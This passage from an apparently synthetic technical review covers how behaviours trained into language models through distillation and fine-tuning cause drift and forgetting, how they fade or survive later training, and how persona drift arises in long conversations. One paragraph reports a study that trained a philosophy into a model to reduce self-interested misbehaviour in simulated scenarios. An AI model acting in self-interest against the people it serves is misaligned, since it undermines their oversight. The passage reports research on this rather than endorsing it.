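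Training the student on the teacher's text instead of its own made a difference mainly when the task conflicted with how the student already tended to respond. In those cases, the teacher's text raised acquisition by a median of 8 points and had almost no effect on retention. This is consistent with the earlier failure to teach a model a new name by training it on its own answers.

SFT on the same reference answers usually achieved the highest acquisition but lowered retention by 3 to 21 points. In most comparisons, distillation caused less forgetting for the same amount of learning. Thinking Machines' *Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT)* reports a similar pattern in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training on tool use with SFT lowered the model's science score by 9 to 17 points, depending on the learning rate, while self-distillation changed it by −1 to +7 points.

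These tasks reward accuracy, so more learning is always better. When the aim is to copy a prompt, a moving teacher can overshoot by applying the prompt's effect twice. In the film example, once the student hedges 70% of the time, a teacher with the student's weights and the prompt could hedge 98% of the time and raise the student's rate further. *Denser ≠ Better* describes such a loop between teacher and student, which amplified formatting artifacts.

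### Drift depends on what the teacher sees

The hidden context also affects how far the student moves from the original model. Davion and Rui (*Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, 2026) gave the teacher a worked solution, feedback on an earlier attempt, or a rewording of the question. Each type of context came from a larger model, the student's original model with a correctness check, or the original model without the check. With three datasets, this made 27 versions of Qwen2.5-7B, each trained once with LoRA. They measured drift as the reverse KL between the trained and original models on the trained model's answers.

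The kind of context mattered more than where it came from:

| Comparison | Same source, different kind | Same kind, different source |
|---|---|---|
| Largest drift divided by smallest, per token | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| Largest drift divided by smallest, per answer | 2.8 | 1.25 |
| Cosine similarity of the weight changes | 0.26 | 0.57 |

The first two rows are medians and the third is an average. Some of the difference in drift probably comes from differences in answer length, since the trained models' averages ranged from 5 to 622 tokens.

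Drift predicted forgetting poorly. Its correlation with the change in general ability was −0.19 when measured per token and −0.48 per answer. Forgetting also varied by skill. Instruction following fell by up to 8.3 points and programming by up to 6.1, but MMLU never changed by more than 0.21, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed these losses.

Davion and Rui didn't test standing instructions, the category that includes system prompts, so their figures are no guide to how much drift a behavioural prompt will cause. The strength of the new behaviour isn't a measure of the damage either. *How to train your model organism* (2026) shows pairs of models that display a target behaviour about equally often but differ greatly in how well they hold a conversation, because their developers trained them differently.

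### Does the behaviour survive further training?

A behaviour trained into the weights can be lost when someone changes them again, as developers and their customers often do. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) studied two versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to see things through a philosophy of impermanence. The philosophy was meant to reduce self-interested misbehaviour, which was measured in two simulated scenarios. One version had learned the philosophy through SFT alone. The other had gone through midtraining, a stage of training on synthetic documents, before SFT.

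Both versions then had more SFT on Qwen's own answers to general questions. At the worst point, the SFT-only version had lost 88% of the installed effect and the midtrained version 39%, though each figure comes from a single run. Both versions also improved on a test of graduate-level science, where the original training had lowered their scores. The extra training seems to have moved them back towards their old defaults in general, so they regained lost skill as well as losing some of the new behaviour.

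The model kept both the behaviour and most of its science score when the researchers mixed Qwen's answers to general questions into the behavioural training from the start. When they added those answers afterwards, the score recovered but the behaviour weakened.

A steering edit stored in the weights can also lose its effect. Glass and colleagues amplified brevity in five models and then fine-tuned all the weights on ordinary data. On average, 73% of the shortening remained after SFT, and all of it remained after reinforcement learning from human feedback. After SFT, the three Llama models kept the whole effect, Qwen3-14B kept 29% and SOLAR-10.7B kept none. Most of the effect disappeared for a second behaviour, which a small part of the SFT data contradicted.

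Fine-tuning never reversed more than 0.79% of the edit. Other changes in the model must have offset the edit, so a developer who finds it intact still has to test the behaviour.

A model can appear to relapse without losing what training installed. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) trained models to be less influenced by cues in a prompt, then fine-tuned them for 125 steps on harmless instructions. The Gemma models lost 19% to 45% of their improvement, depending on the method. But the same fine-tuning also made the untreated model follow cues more often, and after the researchers subtracted that increase, the remaining relapse was indistinguishable from zero.

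The objective used in later training also matters. In *Objective Matters* (2026), SFT on school mathematics noticeably shifted the personality of Llama-3.1-8B only after 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. Adding a KL penalty for moving away from the original model prevented almost all the shift. A developer could use the same penalty to protect an installed disposition, with the model that already has the disposition as the reference.

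Some traits can also last through a chain of models, each trained on its predecessor's output. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), the first model learned a trait from text about owls, and each later model was trained on numbers. The trait appeared in 56% of the second model's answers and in 21% nine models later. Its trace in the activations faded more slowly. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that repeatedly training on a model's own text usually preserved or weakened a trait and seldom strengthened it.

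### Restoring a lost behaviour

A developer who keeps an earlier copy of the model can use it to repair the damage. In October 2025, Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* described an experiment that taught Qwen3-8B the contents of the company's internal documents. The training weakened its ability to follow instructions, so the researchers distilled that ability back from the original Qwen3-8B, using chat prompts unrelated to the documents:

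| Model | Questions about the documents | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70% model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

The chat data consisted of the original model's own answers, yet no mixture fully preserved its performance. Even SFT on only its own samples made Qwen3-32B worse at following instructions. Thinking Machines suggests that each batch differs slightly from the model's full distribution, so training changes the model slightly, and the remaining samples no longer quite match it. On-policy distillation avoids this by drawing new samples as the student changes, and it keeps training the student towards a fixed teacher, which counters drift.

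The same repair should work for an installed disposition if the teacher has it too. A copy saved before the developer installed the disposition would bring back the old default. The teacher should instead be a copy saved afterwards or the original model with its prompt, so it is worth keeping the prompt.

At least one major developer already does something similar. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), GLM-5's developer finishes the model's training by distilling from an earlier checkpoint to recover skills that weakened during successive rounds of reinforcement learning.

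### Long conversations

Training removes one possible cause of drift in long conversations. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites the hypothesis that a growing conversation gradually outweighs the system prompt, and a trained default doesn't depend on a prompt. But the conversation still influences every new token, so a trained model could still drift.

*ContextEcho* shows how strong that influence can be. The researchers copied real coding sessions at various points and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. In a new chat, a model might reply that it has no preferences, but after a long session it might choose Python. A judge scored from 0 to 3 how well the answers kept to the usual assistant manner. In 17 of 23 models, the score was at least 0.30 points lower after a real session than after meaningless filler of the same length.

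The drift had often appeared by the first measurement and didn't build up steadily. Summarising the conversation to save space didn't reliably remove it. One short reminder of how to behave restored the usual manner in nearly all the models measured, though tests with placebo reminders suggest the interruption mattered more than the wording.

*The Assistant Axis* also suggests that drift depends more on a conversation's content than on its length. In chats of up to 15 turns with no system prompt, the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how assistant-like the model's activations were in its next answer. A developer should therefore test a trained disposition both in long conversations and on the subjects that caused drift, such as philosophy and therapy.

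The paper's remedy, activation capping, is a form of steering that acts only when the model drifts too far. If v is the assistant direction, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest acceptable value of h·v, then

h → h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

The formula leaves an activation unchanged if h·v is above τ and raises h·v to τ if it is below. A developer could apply the same formula to a trained disposition that has a clear direction, but would have to keep the software that does the capping.

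There is little direct evidence that trained personas drift less than prompted ones. *Point of Order* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2025) simulated long public meetings with personas based on real officials. The average drift was 0.080 for fine-tuned models and 0.128 for models with only a prompt, but the individual measures disagree. With GPT-OSS-120B, a classifier judged whether each remark came from the right speaker. The share it accepted changed by 0.14 over the meeting for the fine-tuned version and 0.02 for the prompted one. When a classifier had to choose between all the speakers, the changes were 0.03 and 0.14. The fine-tuned models also kept their persona prompts, so the study doesn't show what happens without the prompt. Testing that would require running the same long conversations with a prompted model and a student distilled from it.
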